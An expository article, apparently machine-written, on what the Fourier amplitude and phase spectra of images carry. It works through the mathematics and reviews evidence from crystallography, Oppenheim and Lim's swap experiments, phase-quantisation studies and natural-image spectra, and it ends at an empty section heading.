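# Fourier amplitude and phase in images: what each carries, and whether changing amplitude preserves content

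## Amplitude, phase and the claim that amplitude carries no meaning

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of gratings, patterns of parallel light and dark bars whose brightness rises and falls as a smooth wave. Each grating has an orientation and a spatial frequency, which is the number of light-dark cycles that fit into a given width of the image. Its amplitude is how strong it is, and its phase sets where its bright bars fall. The amplitudes of all the gratings make up the image's amplitude spectrum, and their phases make up its phase spectrum. The two spectra together are enough to rebuild the image exactly.

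When a computer combines the phase spectrum of one photograph with the amplitude spectrum of another, viewers mostly recognise the photograph that supplied the phases. Many computer-vision researchers have concluded that amplitude holds only low-level statistics while phase holds the meaning, and that a program can therefore alter the amplitudes freely. That conclusion combines several claims that need different evidence, and they are easier to separate once the mathematics is clear.

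### An image as a sum of gratings

Take a grey-scale image with $H$ rows and $W$ columns, and write $x(h,w)$ for the brightness of the pixel in row $h$ and column $w$. Catal, Gumus and Ünlü (2026), in *PhaseCLIP*, a system for classifying satellite pictures, give the standard definition of its two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform:

$$F(u,v)=\sum_{h,w}x(h,w)\,e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{uh}{H}+\frac{vw}{W}\right)}$$

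The sum runs over every pixel, with rows and columns numbered from 0. Here $u$ counts the cycles of a grating down the image and $v$ counts the cycles across it. Brayer, in teaching notes on the transform, prints a grating with 4 cycles across and 16 down, whose bars lie close to horizontal, beside one with 32 across and 2 down, whose bars are nearly vertical. To find $F(u,v)$ the computer multiplies the image by the grating, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products. The answer is a complex number because it has to hold two facts: how much of the grating the image contains, and where the bars fall. (For a colour picture, programs usually transform the red, green and blue channels one at a time.)

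The polar form separates those two facts:

$$F(u,v)=|F(u,v)|\,e^{i\varphi(u,v)}$$

The magnitude $|F|$ is the amplitude and the angle $\varphi$ is the phase. The inverse transform adds the gratings back together, each with its own amplitude and phase, and divides by the number of pixels. Fleet and Jepson (2005), in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, describe the transform as an orthogonal change of basis, in effect a rotation of the coordinate axes, so it loses no information in either direction.

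At $u=v=0$ the "grating" is a uniform field, and its coefficient $F(0,0)$ is the sum of all the pixel values, which equals the mean brightness times $HW$.

The other coefficients come in pairs. Because pixel values are real numbers, $F(-u,-v)$ is the complex conjugate of $F(u,v)$: it has the same amplitude and the opposite phase. The two members of a pair add up to a single visible grating,

$$\frac{2|F(u,v)|}{HW}\cos\left(2\pi\left(\frac{uh}{H}+\frac{vw}{W}\right)+\varphi(u,v)\right)$$

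so half of the coefficients are redundant. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for neural networks, has 50,176 pixel values. Its transform has 25,090 independent amplitudes, 25,086 independent phases, and four coefficients for which the phase is only a plus or minus sign. If phase matters more than amplitude, it is not because there is more of it.

### What the amplitudes determine

Parseval's theorem equates the sum of squared pixel values with the sum of squared amplitudes, up to a constant:

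$$\sum_{h,w}x(h,w)^2=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}|F(u,v)|^2$$

The right-hand side contains no phases. Without the zero-frequency term, the amplitudes give the variance of the pixel values, a common measure of contrast. The amplitudes therefore fix the mean brightness and overall contrast of an image, and randomising the phases of the gratings changes neither.

They fix a good deal more than that. Lay a copy of the image over the original, slide it $a$ pixels down and $b$ pixels across, multiply the overlapping pixels and add up the products. Doing this for every possible displacement gives the autocorrelation:

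$$r(a,b)=\sum_{h,w}x(h,w)\,x(h+a,w+b)$$

The Fourier transform of the autocorrelation $r$ is the power spectrum, $|F|^2$, so the amplitude spectrum and the autocorrelation contain the same information. (In one dimension this is a special case of the correlation theorem, which DSPRelated's *Fourier Theorems for the DFT* proves.) Both describe how alike two pixels tend to be at each distance and direction, averaged over the whole image. For example, the autocorrelation of a ploughed field is high at the spacing of the furrows. This information is precisely what "low-level statistics" means, and it includes everything about an image that one can express as averages over pairs of pixels.

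The amplitudes do not record an image's position. Shifting an image by $(a,b)$ multiplies each coefficient by $e^{-2\pi i(ua/H+vb/W)}$, which has magnitude one, so only the phases change. (This is exact when pixels that leave at one edge reappear at the opposite edge. Panning a camera brings in new scenery, which changes the amplitudes somewhat.) Reversing a signal also leaves its amplitudes unchanged. Kundur points out in *Magnitude and Phase* that a sound recording has the same amplitude spectrum played forwards and backwards. The equivalent for a photograph is rotating it by 180 degrees.

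If anything, this suggests that the amplitude spectrum does bear on content, though people sometimes take it as evidence of the opposite. A picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat whether the cat is on the left or the right of the frame. A description that stays the same when the cat moves leaves out the picture's layout, but it might still be a good clue to the animal.

### Four samples worked through

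A signal of four samples is short enough to check by hand. Its transform has four coefficients: the mean term, a one-cycle wave, a two-cycle wave (the highest frequency that four samples can represent), and the mirror partner of the one-cycle wave.

| Signal | Coefficients | Amplitudes | Phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0°, 0°, 0°, 0° |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1, −i, −1, i | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0°, −90°, 180°, 90° |
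| (0.5, 0.25, 0, 0.25) | 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0°, 0°, none, 0° |
| (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | 1, 1, −1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0°, 0°, 180°, 0° |

The signal (1, 0, 0, 0) is a single event at the first position. All four waves have amplitude 1 and phase 0, so they all peak at that position and cancel everywhere else. Shifting the event by one sample gives (0, 1, 0, 0). The amplitudes stay the same, but the phases change so that the waves all peak at the second position.

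If we keep the phases of the unshifted event and multiply its amplitudes by (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5), the inverse transform gives (0.5, 0.25, 0, 0.25). The event has blurred without moving. Its peak is still at the first position, at half its height, and the rest has spread to the neighbours on either side (the last sample is a neighbour of the first because the signal wraps around). These multipliers are those of an ordinary blur. Fleet and Jepson show that averaging each sample with its neighbours, with weights ¼, ½ and ¼, multiplies a wave of frequency $\omega$ by $(1+\cos\omega)/2$. At the four frequencies here, that factor is 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5.

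The blur does not preserve every phase, though. It reduces the coefficient of the two-cycle wave to zero, and a zero coefficient has no phase. The signal (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) in the last row of the table differs from the single event only in the phase of that wave, and the blur turns both signals into (0.5, 0.25, 0, 0.25). It is then impossible to tell from the result which of the two was blurred. Changing only the amplitudes therefore does not guarantee that the phase information survives.

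That last row also shows why the definition of phase needs care. *Phase Matching for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Hu, Du and colleagues, 2023) and *Generalized Category Discovery under Domain Shift* (2025) both write the phase as the arctangent of the imaginary part divided by the real part. That ratio is 0 for coefficients of both 1 and −1. Taken literally, the formula therefore assigns the same phases to (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5), which are different signals with the same amplitudes. Catal and colleagues use the two-argument arctangent, which depends on the sign of each part and so gives the two signals different phases.

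### The usual ways of changing amplitude

The mildest change is scaling, which multiplies every amplitude by the same number. Scaling every amplitude except the zero-frequency term changes only the image's contrast.

A zero-phase filter, such as a Gaussian blur (an average with bell-shaped weights), multiplies different frequencies by different non-negative numbers. Multiplying a coefficient by a negative number would turn its phase by 180 degrees, and DSPRelated's *Zero Phase Filters Even Impulse* makes a positive response in the frequencies that the filter passes part of the definition. Some everyday blurs don't meet this condition. Averaging each sample with its two neighbours in equal thirds multiplies a wave by $(1+2\cos\omega)/3$, which is −⅓ for the finest wave, so light and dark bars at that scale trade places. *CouCE* (2026) and similar work can choose their own amplitude changes,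 but the blur in a real image may change phase too. *S2ML* (2025), a method for filling gaps in depth maps, counts deblurring among the repair tasks in which the damage mainly affects amplitude and leaves the phase unchanged, but this is true only of some blurs, including the Gaussian, and not of the equal-weights average.

Whitening flattens an image's amplitude spectrum. The simplest way to do this is to set every amplitude to one, which produces a phase-only image. In natural images, amplitude falls roughly in inverse proportion to spatial frequency (the 1/f spectrum), so whitening strengthens fine gratings relative to coarse ones, and the result looks like a drawing of the image's edges. Hu and colleagues compared phase-only images with the output of the Laplacian, a standard edge detector, and found a cosine similarity of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical up to scale.

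The remaining two operations borrow amplitudes from elsewhere. An amplitude swap takes the whole amplitude spectrum of a second image. Amplitude mixing takes a weighted average,

$$\hat{A}=(1-\lambda)A_1+\lambda A_2$$

and combines it with the phases of the first image. Hu and colleagues draw $\lambda$ at random between 0 and a limit, which they set to 1 for three of their four main test collections and to 0.2 for the other. At $\lambda=1$ mixing becomes a swap.

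Contrast adjustment, whitening and amplitude swaps all multiply each Fourier coefficient by a non-negative number. In a swap, that number is the second image's amplitude divided by the first's, which can be very large at frequencies where the first image has almost no amplitude. If the first image is a blurred photograph, the phases of its finest gratings may be little more than rounding error, and a swap or whitening will amplify those gratings. A mild contrast adjustment is therefore much more likely than a full swap to leave a picture intact, although both change only the amplitude.

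### How researchers state the claim

Hu and colleagues make the strongest version of this claim. They work on domain generalisation, which means training a network on some kinds of image (domains), such as photographs and paintings, so that it also works on a kind it has never seen, such as sketches. Their causal model of how images arise assumes that amplitude is "only dependent on the domain information", whereas phase depends on both the domain and the object. As a corollary, the category of an image depends on its phase alone. They omit the proof of this corollary, saying that experiments have already verified it. From their own work they cite a set of reconstructions, in which images rebuilt from phase alone keep their contours and images rebuilt from amplitude alone do not.

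Their second argument for why a change of domain should disturb amplitude more than phase is that amplitudes can grow without limit, while phases stay between 0 and $2\pi$. This argument fails because phase is bounded only in the sense that angles repeat after a full turn, and a shift of half a turn is enough to move every bright bar of a grating to where a dark one was.

Other recent wordings are looser. *S2ML* describes amplitude and phase as "representing energy distribution and semantic information, respectively". *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (2026) calls amplitude a "comparatively content-agnostic energy profile", where "comparatively" allows that amplitude may carry some content. *Towards Principled Dataset Distillation* (2026) makes a more careful claim that is hard to dispute, which is that phase encodes most of the structure and edges, and amplitude mainly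 controls how energy is spread across frequencies.

Applications of the claim tend to go further than its wording. *Test-time Fourier Style Calibration for Domain Generalization* (2022) argues that its method preserves the semantic information in the phase because it modifies only amplitude. *CouCE* treats randomising the amplitudes as a causal intervention that changes appearance and preserves semantic content. Both apply this to feature maps, the grids of numbers inside a network, rather than to the image itself. The classical evidence comes from people looking at pictures and saying what they see. People can't identify objects in a feature map this way, so extending the claim from pixels to features needs separate support.

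The claim that phase is free of domain information is also doubtful. *Domain Generalization through Attenuation of Domain-Specific Information* (2025) scored images on an index of domain invariance and got 0.19 for amplitude-only reconstructions and 0.10 for phase-only ones. It concludes that phase also contains domain-specific information and that a method should filter both. This is compatible with Hu and colleagues' model, which already lets the domain affect the phase, but it is evidence against equating amplitude with style and phase with content.

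### Three claims that do not entail one another

The literature contains at least three separate claims about amplitude.

- The recognition claim: people still recognise the same content after someone changes the amplitude spectrum.
- The no-information claim: the amplitude spectrum offers no clue to what the image shows.
- The model claim: a neural network's answer does not depend on the amplitude spectrum, or should not.

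Yang, Lao and colleagues (2020) start from the recognition claim in *Phase Consistent Ecological Domain Adaptation*. They replace the amplitudes of a panda photograph with those of a bear, a tourist landmark and a landscape in turn, and the result still shows a panda each time. From this they infer that semantic information appears to be in the phase and not in the amplitude, which is the no-information claim. Hu and colleagues add the model claim, asserting that the key to a robust visual system is to use the phase spectrum and have low sensitivity to the amplitude spectrum.

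The panda example does not show that amplitude carries no meaning. A driver who cannot tell red from green can still obey a traffic light by the position of the lamps, but that does not make the colours meaningless. Similarly, the content of a picture may be available from the phases and also, in part, from the amplitudes. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto explain that the transform builds edges out of gratings that share their general direction, which is partly why most outdoor photographs have high amplitudes along the horizontal and vertical axes of the spectrum. Someone who saw only the amplitudes could use this pattern to guess, better than chance, whether a scene contained buildings, even though a street in a photograph would still be recognisable if those amplitudes were damped.

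Catal and colleagues added small trainable modules to CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and tested it on five collections of satellite images. With modules that used only amplitude, mean accuracy was 82.36%, against 79.63% for the best conventional method. Training the modules on phase first and then on amplitude raised it to 84.28%. They present this gain as a case for phase, but the finished modules in this version take amplitude as their input, and phase training only supplied the starting weights. Amplitude is evidently useful here, but the results don't cleanly refute the claim that amplitude carries no information, because CLIP received the ordinary pixels throughout and some of the spectra came from patches of 16 by 16 pixels, where knowing the patch already gives a rough position.

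The no-information claim does not entail the recognition claim either. A radio's volume setting carries no information about the news, but nobody can hear the news at zero volume. Even if amplitude were statistically unrelated to content, a person would still need some amplitude at visible frequencies to see where the gratings line up. In the four-sample example, the blur destroyed the phase of the two-cycle wave, whether or not the wave's amplitude carried any information about content.

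What people can recognise does not settle what a network computes. *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* cites work from 2021 which found that convolutional networks, image classifiers built from small learned filters, rely on amplitude more than humans do. The recognition claim can therefore hold for a picture that such a network gets wrong. The opposite case is a network whose first step sets every amplitude to one. Its output cannot depend on amplitude, so the descriptive half of the model claim is true of it by construction. If it classifies a photograph correctly, it will still do so after the contrast is cut to a thousandth, provided the pixel values are stored with enough decimal places, although a person would see a grey rectangle. This network does not show that amplitudes are uninformative, because it discards them without using them.

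Even if amplitude alone did not indicate content, a network might still come to depend on it by accident, for example because every cow in its training set happened to be slightly out of focus. It might even be right to depend on it. For example, an image could contain a single grating that is either strong or weak and has a phase of either 0 or 180 degrees, with all four combinations equally common. Strong gratings at 0 degrees and weak ones at 180 belong to category A, and the other two combinations belong to category B. Neither amplitude nor phase alone helps to tell A from B, but together they always determine the category.

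Real photographs are not that contrived, but networks still seem to do better with both amplitude and phase. *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization* (2021), which helped popularise amplitude mixing, tested networks trained on phase-only images. Their performance dropped when they had to generalise from cartoons or art to photographs, and the authors conjecture that doing well on photographs may require amplitude too.

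## 1961 to 1982: experiments with phase-only and swapped images

The idea that phase matters more than amplitude came from X-ray crystallography, the study of how atoms are arranged in crystals. A crystal scatters an X-ray beam into a pattern of spots, and the intensity of each spot is proportional to the square of one Fourier amplitude of the crystal's electron density. The intensities do not reveal the phases. According to the International Union of Crystallography's *structure analysis*, an experiment may yield between 100 and 20,000 intensities. If the phases were also known, a simple sum of waves would give the structure.

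Crystallographers therefore propose an arrangement of atoms, calculate the phases it would produce, and combine those phases with the measured amplitudes. The proposal passes this test if the resulting map has peaks of the right height at the proposed atoms and none elsewhere. But the calculated phases come from the proposal, so if a map mostly follows its phases, it will tend to match the proposal even when the proposal is wrong. Ramachandran and Srinivasan (1961), in *An apparent paradox in crystal structure analysis*, examined what happens to the test when the amplitudes and phases belong to different structures.

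### Crystals with the wrong amplitudes

Srinivasan (1961), in *The significance of the phase synthesis*, kept the correct phases of a known structure and replaced its amplitudes in four ways. He gave every wave the root mean square of the correct amplitudes. He drew amplitudes at random from the correct set. He made them as anti-correlated with the correct ones as he could, so that strong waves became weak and weak ones strong. Finally, he took them from an entirely different structure. He concluded that the phases matter more than the amplitudes.

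Twenty years later, Oppenheim and Lim (1981), in *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, reproduced three of these maps, for L-tyrosine hydrochloride. The first used a constant amplitude that tapered to zero at the highest measured frequencies. Most of its atoms were in the right place, and a few had about the right relative strength. The map with foreign amplitudes also resembled the structure that supplied the phases. Oppenheim and Lim left out the anti-correlated trial. It is the hardest of the four because a random or foreign amplitude is at least sometimes about right.

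Srinivasan also ran the trials on a centrosymmetric projection, a view of the crystal that looks the same after half a turn. With the origin at the centre of symmetry, every phase in such a view is either 0 or 180 degrees, so each wave's phase can be written as a plus or minus sign. These signs were enough to put the atoms roughly in the right places.

Crystals are a favourable case, though, because the map consists of compact peaks on a nearly empty background, and an atom is close enough to a point that it contributes to all the measured frequencies. A constant amplitude is therefore a fair guess on average. In a photograph, by contrast, the amplitudes at low frequencies can be thousands of times higher than those at high ones. Success also meant getting the atoms' positions right. Peak heights, which crystallographers use to identify the elements, were only partly preserved. According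 to an Indian National Science Academy (INSA) memoir, Srinivasan's group went on to propose weighting functions for improving maps in the early stages of an analysis, so the choice of amplitudes still mattered in practice.

In 1966 Srinivasan and Chandrasekaran made the comparison statistically, by relating the correlation between two structures to the correlation between their reconstructions. According to Oppenheim and Lim, the correlation between phase-only maps stayed very close to the correlation between the structures themselves. The correlation between amplitude-only maps, which use the true amplitudes and set every phase to zero, varied over a much smaller range. This is partly because every amplitude-only map has a large peak in the same place, where all the waves are at their maximum, so even the maps of unrelated structures have something in common.

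### Holograms and data compression

Researchers in optics found the same effect with the kinoform, a transparent plate whose varying thickness changes the phase of light but not its strength. Far enough from an object, the light it scatters approximately forms the object's Fourier transform, so a glass or film kinoform made from the phases of that pattern produces a phase-only reconstruction of the object.

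Kermisch (1970) calculated what such a plate would project. In Oppenheim and Lim's account, the brightness of the projected image is a series,

$$I=A\left[I_0+\tfrac{1}{8}\,I_0*R+\tfrac{3}{64}\,I_0*R*R+\dots\right]$$

Here $I_0$ is the brightness of the original object, scaled to sum to one, $R$ is the autocorrelation of $I_0$, and the asterisk stands for convolution, which smears one pattern by the shape of another. The first term is a faithful copy of the object, and the rest are increasingly blurred copies laid over it. Kermisch found that the faithful copy accounts for about 78 percent of the light and the blurred copies for the other 22 percent.

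The 78 percent figure measures light and gives little indication of what a viewer could recognise. Because $I_0$ and $R$ each add up to one, the share of each term depends only on its coefficient. The coefficients in the brackets add up to about 1.27, and 1 divided by 1.27 is 78 percent. The object drops out of the calculation, so the answer is the same for a face as for a blank square. Oppenheim and Lim also express the ratio of 78 to 22 as 1.8 bits (its base-two logarithm), but these are not bits that anyone has to store, so they are not comparable with the results from data compression.

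Two studies of compression compared how precisely phase and amplitude must be recorded. Tescher (1973), in *The Role of Phase in Adaptive Image Coding*, found that, for random signals, phase needs about two more bits than amplitude for the same root-mean-square error. Pearlman and Gray (1978) derived a difference of 1.37 bits from the theoretical limits of compression, for fairly high bit rates. Each bit doubles the number of levels, so phase needs about 2.6 to 4 times as many levels as amplitude.

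A Fourier coefficient can be drawn as an arrow of length $A$. A small phase error of $\delta$ radians moves the tip sideways by about $A\delta$, along a circle whose circumference is $2\pi A$, or about 6.3 times the arrow's length. An amplitude error moves the tip along the arrow's direction, where the range is smaller, since most arrows in a random signal are no longer than two or three times the typical length. This is why phase needs more levels than amplitude if the levels are to be equally far apart in both directions.

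The same calculation applies to signals without meaning, such as the hiss of an untuned radio. It shows that phase errors substantially reduce quality as measured by squared error, which is useful for designing compression schemes but is weak evidence about content. It also doesn't show that amplitude can be discarded. Espy and Lim (1982) considered a scheme that codes only the phases and calculates the signal from them, which is possible because the phases of most finite signals determine the signal up to a scale factor. For the same mean square error, this scheme needed a considerably higher bit rate than coding both amplitude and phase.

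### Pictures and speech at MIT

The best-known experiments come from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Phase in Speech and Pictures* (1979), Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues wrote that phase was well known to matter more than amplitude in many images, citing 1975 work by Huang, Burnett and Deczky. They added a parallel experiment on speech and tried to explain why phase-only signals are so intelligible.

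For pictures, they compared a photograph with its amplitude-only and phase-only reconstructions. The amplitude-only image was a small bright region near the origin on a dark background and did not resemble the photograph. Many features of the photograph were recognisable in the phase-only image, which looked like the original without its coarse gratings and with some added noise.

The amplitude-only image is not an entirely fair test of what amplitude carries. Setting every phase to zero makes all the gratings peak at one point, as in the four-sample signal (1, 0, 0, 0), so a bright blob appears there whatever the photograph showed. A computer could still recover all the amplitudes exactly by transforming the image, but a person can't by looking at it. The experiment shows that people don't recognise a scene from its amplitudes when they see them in this form, but it doesn't show that the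 amplitudes have nothing to do with the scene.

Oppenheim and Lim repeated the comparison in 1981. Both papers also include a third reconstruction, which combines the original's phases with an average amplitude spectrum. The 1981 average came from five pictures largely unrelated to the original. The result looked more natural than the phase-only image with constant amplitudes. The average spectrum contained nothing specific to the photograph, but it had the typical fall in amplitude from low to high frequencies. The experiment shows that viewers don't need the photograph's own amplitudes if reasonable ones replace them.

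Oppenheim and Lim then took two pictures, A and B, and made two hybrids, one with the phases of A and the amplitudes of B, and the other with the phases of B and the amplitudes of A. Each hybrid looked more like the picture that supplied its phases. Later work attributed this partly to most photographs having similar amplitude spectra.

Oppenheim and colleagues also used a recording of the sentence "Line up at the screen door". They transformed the whole sentence at once, set every amplitude to one and transformed back. They report that listeners could still understand all of it, although it sounded as if the low frequencies had been filtered out and noise added. The amplitude-only version sounded somewhat like speech, but no words were intelligible. When Oppenheim and Lim swapped the spectra of two sentences, each result again resembled the sentence that had supplied its phases.

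They saw a practical use in repairing blurred pictures. A Gaussian blur leaves the phases alone, so they combined the phases of a blurred photograph with the average amplitudes of other pictures, or with an estimate of the original amplitudes. They also treated an out-of-focus lens with a circular aperture as leaving phase approximately unchanged. This holds for coarse gratings, but a strongly defocused lens reverses the light and dark bars of some finer ones, as the equal-weights average does.

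Unlike blur, noise corrupts both the amplitude and phase spectra. Oppenheim and Lim took a picture with heavy random noise (a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 decibels) and replaced first only its amplitudes, then only its phases, with those of the clean picture. The standard noise filters of the time adjusted only amplitude, and they took the comparison as a sign that estimating the phases as well could improve the restoration.

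### When phase alone fails

Both MIT papers describe cases where a phase-only signal is useless, partly because of whitening. Setting all amplitudes to one whitens the signal by multiplying each coefficient by $1/|F|$. This brings out the edges of a typical photograph, but it also removes every peak and dip in its spectrum that is peculiar to the signal, and Oppenheim and Lim warn that this could obliterate important features. They therefore propose that phase-only signals stay intelligible if the amplitude spectrum is "sufficiently smooth".

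Oppenheim and colleagues connect smoothness with the autocorrelation. Let $g$ be the amplitude-only version of a one-dimensional signal, and let $\tau_g$ be its duration, meaning the root-mean-square distance of its energy from the origin. The first steps of their derivation amount to

$$\tau_g^2=\frac{\int |F(\omega)|^2\left(\frac{d}{d\omega}\log|F(\omega)|\right)^2d\omega}{\int |F(\omega)|^2\,d\omega}$$

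The right-hand side is the average squared slope of the log amplitude, with most weight on the strongest frequencies. If the spectrum is smooth, the slopes are small and $g$ is short. The autocorrelation is $g$ convolved with itself, so it is short too, and samples some distance apart are only weakly correlated. An image of a brick wall fails the condition because the bricks repeat at regular intervals, which concentrates the amplitude in sharp peaks. Oppenheim and colleagues only speculated about the converse, that signals with a short autocorrelation tend to have smooth spectra, and they didn't test the condition on a range of pictures.

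Their most extreme counterexample is a recording of a sentence, followed by a loud click, followed by the same sentence backwards. The recording is symmetrical about the click, so every wave in it has either a crest or a trough there. If the click is loud enough, they all have crests. The phases then record only the time of the click, so setting every amplitude to one leaves a click in the middle of silence.

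A listener would have fully understood the first half of that recording, though its words were encoded entirely in the amplitudes. Two such recordings of equal length have identical phases even when their sentences differ, so swapping their amplitudes would swap the sentences. The same construction works for any zero-phase image, which rules out a general law that content follows phase.

A steady vowel is a more natural example. Vowels differ chiefly in their formants, the frequencies at which the speaker's vocal tract resonates. In a long, unchanging "ah" these appear as broad peaks in the amplitude spectrum, and whitening flattens them. Oppenheim and Lim show the spectrogram of a vowel before and after whitening, and conclude that the essential features are gone. An ordinary sentence survives whitening because its vowels and consonants keep changing. The spectrum of the whole sentence averages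 over many different sets of formants and is fairly smooth, so whitening it leaves the formants of each moment more or less intact.

This also explains why the length of the analysed stretch matters. Engineers already knew that phase is relatively unimportant for short stretches of speech. Oppenheim and colleagues cite an experiment with a homomorphic vocoder, a device that rebuilds speech from a series of short vocal-tract responses. The speech was highly intelligible with the correct amplitudes and zero phase in each response, but lost almost all intelligibility with the correct phases and constant amplitudes. Amplitude mattered more than phase here, the reverse of the result for whole sentences, because each transform covered only a short stretch.

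In a long transform, the phases encode when each sound occurs, but in a short one the position of the window already gives most of that information, and the amplitudes describe which sound it is. Oppenheim and Lim conclude that, for coding, the relative importance of amplitude and phase changes with the size of the transform. They also caution that although phase is important in a whole picture, the phase behaviour of a small image filter isn't necessarily as important. Their results therefore may not hold for a program that transforms small patches.

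### How later authors cite the 1981 paper

Oppenheim and Lim say that phase-only signals keep many important features in some situations, and that discarding the true amplitudes destroys aspects of the signal that matter less for the task at hand. These claims are more modest than the paper's reputation suggests. They review several explanations for why phase preserves these features, but consider none general or fully conclusive.

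Thomson, Foster and Summers (2000), in *Human sensitivity to phase perturbations in natural images*, credit Oppenheim and Lim with the stronger claim that a pattern can be recognised without any variation in its amplitude spectrum, provided the phases are adequately coded. The steady vowel in Oppenheim and Lim's 1981 paper is a counterexample.

Recent machine learning papers tend to report the swap correctly and add an interpretation. *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* describes the hybrid as recognisable as the image that supplied the phase, which is what Oppenheim and Lim observed. The description of amplitude as comparatively "content-agnostic" goes beyond their experiments and is wrong for the vowel. Catal and colleagues add that a hybrid's texture energy follows the image that supplied the amplitude. This may well be true, but Oppenheim and Lim judged only which original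 the hybrid resembled more.

*Generalized Category Discovery under Domain Shift* states that phase captures the semantic information of an image "even in the absence of amplitude", which takes the term "phase-only" too literally. A phase-only image still has amplitudes, either set to a constant or taken from elsewhere. If they were all zero, the image would be blank.

Vision scientists have sometimes kept closer to the paper's original scope. *Different symmetries, different mechanisms* (2022) cites it for the point that phase carries most of the spatial structure of natural scenes, then shows artificial patterns with many regular repetitions whose structure is easier to see in the amplitudes. The smoothness condition would predict such exceptions.

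### Recognition with coarse phase

Piotrowski and Campbell (1982) also carried out the swap, and vision scientists often cite their version alongside Oppenheim and Lim's. They then asked how accurate the phases have to be. To test this, they quantised the phases, dividing the full 360 degrees into a few equal intervals and moving every phase to the middle of its interval. According to Thomson and colleagues, Piotrowski and Campbell found that people could still recognise natural images after severe quantisation.

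A short calculation makes this less surprising. With $n$ levels, no phase moves by more than $180/n$ degrees. If the original phases are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation between the original image and the quantised one is

$$\frac{\sin(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

on average. That is 0.90 for four levels, 0.83 for three and 0.64 for two. Four levels take only two bits per phase, and the picture has kept most of its resemblance to the original.

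Quantising phase to two levels, 0 and 180 degrees, makes every coefficient a real number, and an image whose coefficients are all real looks the same after half a turn. The quantised picture therefore contains the scene and an equally strong upside-down copy. This problem did not arise with Srinivasan's centrosymmetric crystal, which already had that symmetry.

Piotrowski and Campbell's result seems to conflict with the finding that phase needs more bits than amplitude, but the two are based on different measures of success. A compression engineer counts every departure from the original pixel values, while a viewer can recognize a face despite a lot of noise. The dominance of phase in swapped images therefore doesn't mean that recognition depends on exact phases, and a method that keeps every phase fixed preserves more than a viewer needs to name the object.

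Opinions on this still differed in 1981. According to Thomson and colleagues, Julesz and Schumer claimed that year that the slightest scrambling of the phases makes an image unrecognisable. Thomson and colleagues' own demonstrations suggest that the effect depends on the image. They blended each image with an altered version of itself, so that one filled the centre and the other the surround, and looked for a visible difference between the two regions. Random phase shifts averaging 22.5 degrees, the same average as in four-level quantisation, were visible in one natural scene but not in another.

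Nearly all of this evidence consists of demonstrations. Oppenheim and Lim showed the swap on a single pair of pictures, printed the originals next to the hybrids, and let readers judge the resemblance by eye. For speech they relied on spectrograms and informal listening. They didn't count correct answers or test viewers who had never seen the originals. The effect is so large that statistics are hardly needed to establish it in those pictures, but one pair can't show how often it occurs or how much harder it makes recognition.

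In *Phase noise and the classification of natural images*, Wichmann, Braun and Gegenfurtner (2006) added a random offset to every phase in a set of photographs. They then flashed two photographs side by side for 50 milliseconds and asked 13 observers which one contained an animal. With offsets of up to 90 degrees in either direction, the observers were still right almost every time. With offsets of up to 120 degrees, they were right in more than 75 percent of trials, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

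## 1987 to 2004: why a swapped image follows its phase

Oppenheim and Lim's hybrids in *The Importance of Phase in Signals* resembled the pictures that supplied their phases, largely for two reasons. Photographs tend to have similar amplitude spectra, so exchanging those spectra has a limited effect. Amplitudes also can't be negative, so a grating with the wrong amplitude still has its bright bars in the right places, while the wrong phase can put them where the dark bars belong.

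### How similar the spectra are

*Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells* (Field, 1987) analysed six photographs from England and Greece that showed no artificial objects. In all six, amplitude was highest for the coarsest gratings and fell roughly as 1/f. Field had corrected for lens and film blur, which would otherwise have made the fall look steeper.

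He also gave a reason to expect this pattern. Stepping back from a scene turns its coarse gratings into finer ones. If scenes look statistically alike from any distance, every octave (a doubling of frequency) must therefore hold the same energy. The gratings of frequency $f$ lie on a circle of circumference $2\pi f$ in the two-dimensional spectrum. If their power is $k/f^2$, the energy in the octave that starts at $f_0$ is

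$$\int_{f_0}^{2f_0}\frac{k}{f^2}\,2\pi f\,df=2\pi k\ln 2$$

which is the same for every $f_0$. Power that falls as $1/f^2$ means amplitude that falls as $1/f$. As for why scenes should look alike at all distances, *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) cites an explanation that Ruderman published in 1997: images are collages of independent objects whose sizes follow a power law.

Field stressed that six photographs were too few to prove much, and he named a field of grass and the night sky as scenes that wouldn't fit. Larger samples give much the same average. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) averaged the spectra of 12,000 patches of natural images. Power fell along a line with a slope of about −2 on logarithmic axes, which corresponds to −1 for amplitude. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) cut a single photograph of the Okavango Delta in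 Botswana into fifteen patches with varied content and found power slopes of −2.0 ± 0.1.

Individual photographs vary more than this. In 1992 Tolhurst, Tadmor and Chao examined 135 of them, and about a quarter had spectra that were clearly curved on logarithmic axes, so no single slope describes them. In *Role of second- and third-order statistics in the discriminability of natural images*, Thomson and Foster (1997) measured 82 images, including close-ups and textures. The steepness of the power spectrum ranged from 1.57 to 3.10, with a mean of 2.38. For amplitude, the range is 0.79 to 1.55 and the mean is 1.19. Curvature was common, but a straight line fitted every spectrum well, with correlations of at least 0.95.

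Some of the variation depends on what the photograph shows. *Image statistics substantiate Gaudí’s naturalistic design principles* (2025) reports that amplitude falls with spatial frequency at an average slope of 1.01 for natural scenes, 1.17 for buildings by the architect Antoni Gaudí and 1.55 for contemporary buildings. Trees in the picture lowered the average for contemporary buildings from 1.50 to 1.22. Between 1 and 128 cycles per picture, amplitude falls by a factor of about 130 at a slope of 1.01, and by about 1,800 at a slope of 1.55.

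### How much of the original survives a swap

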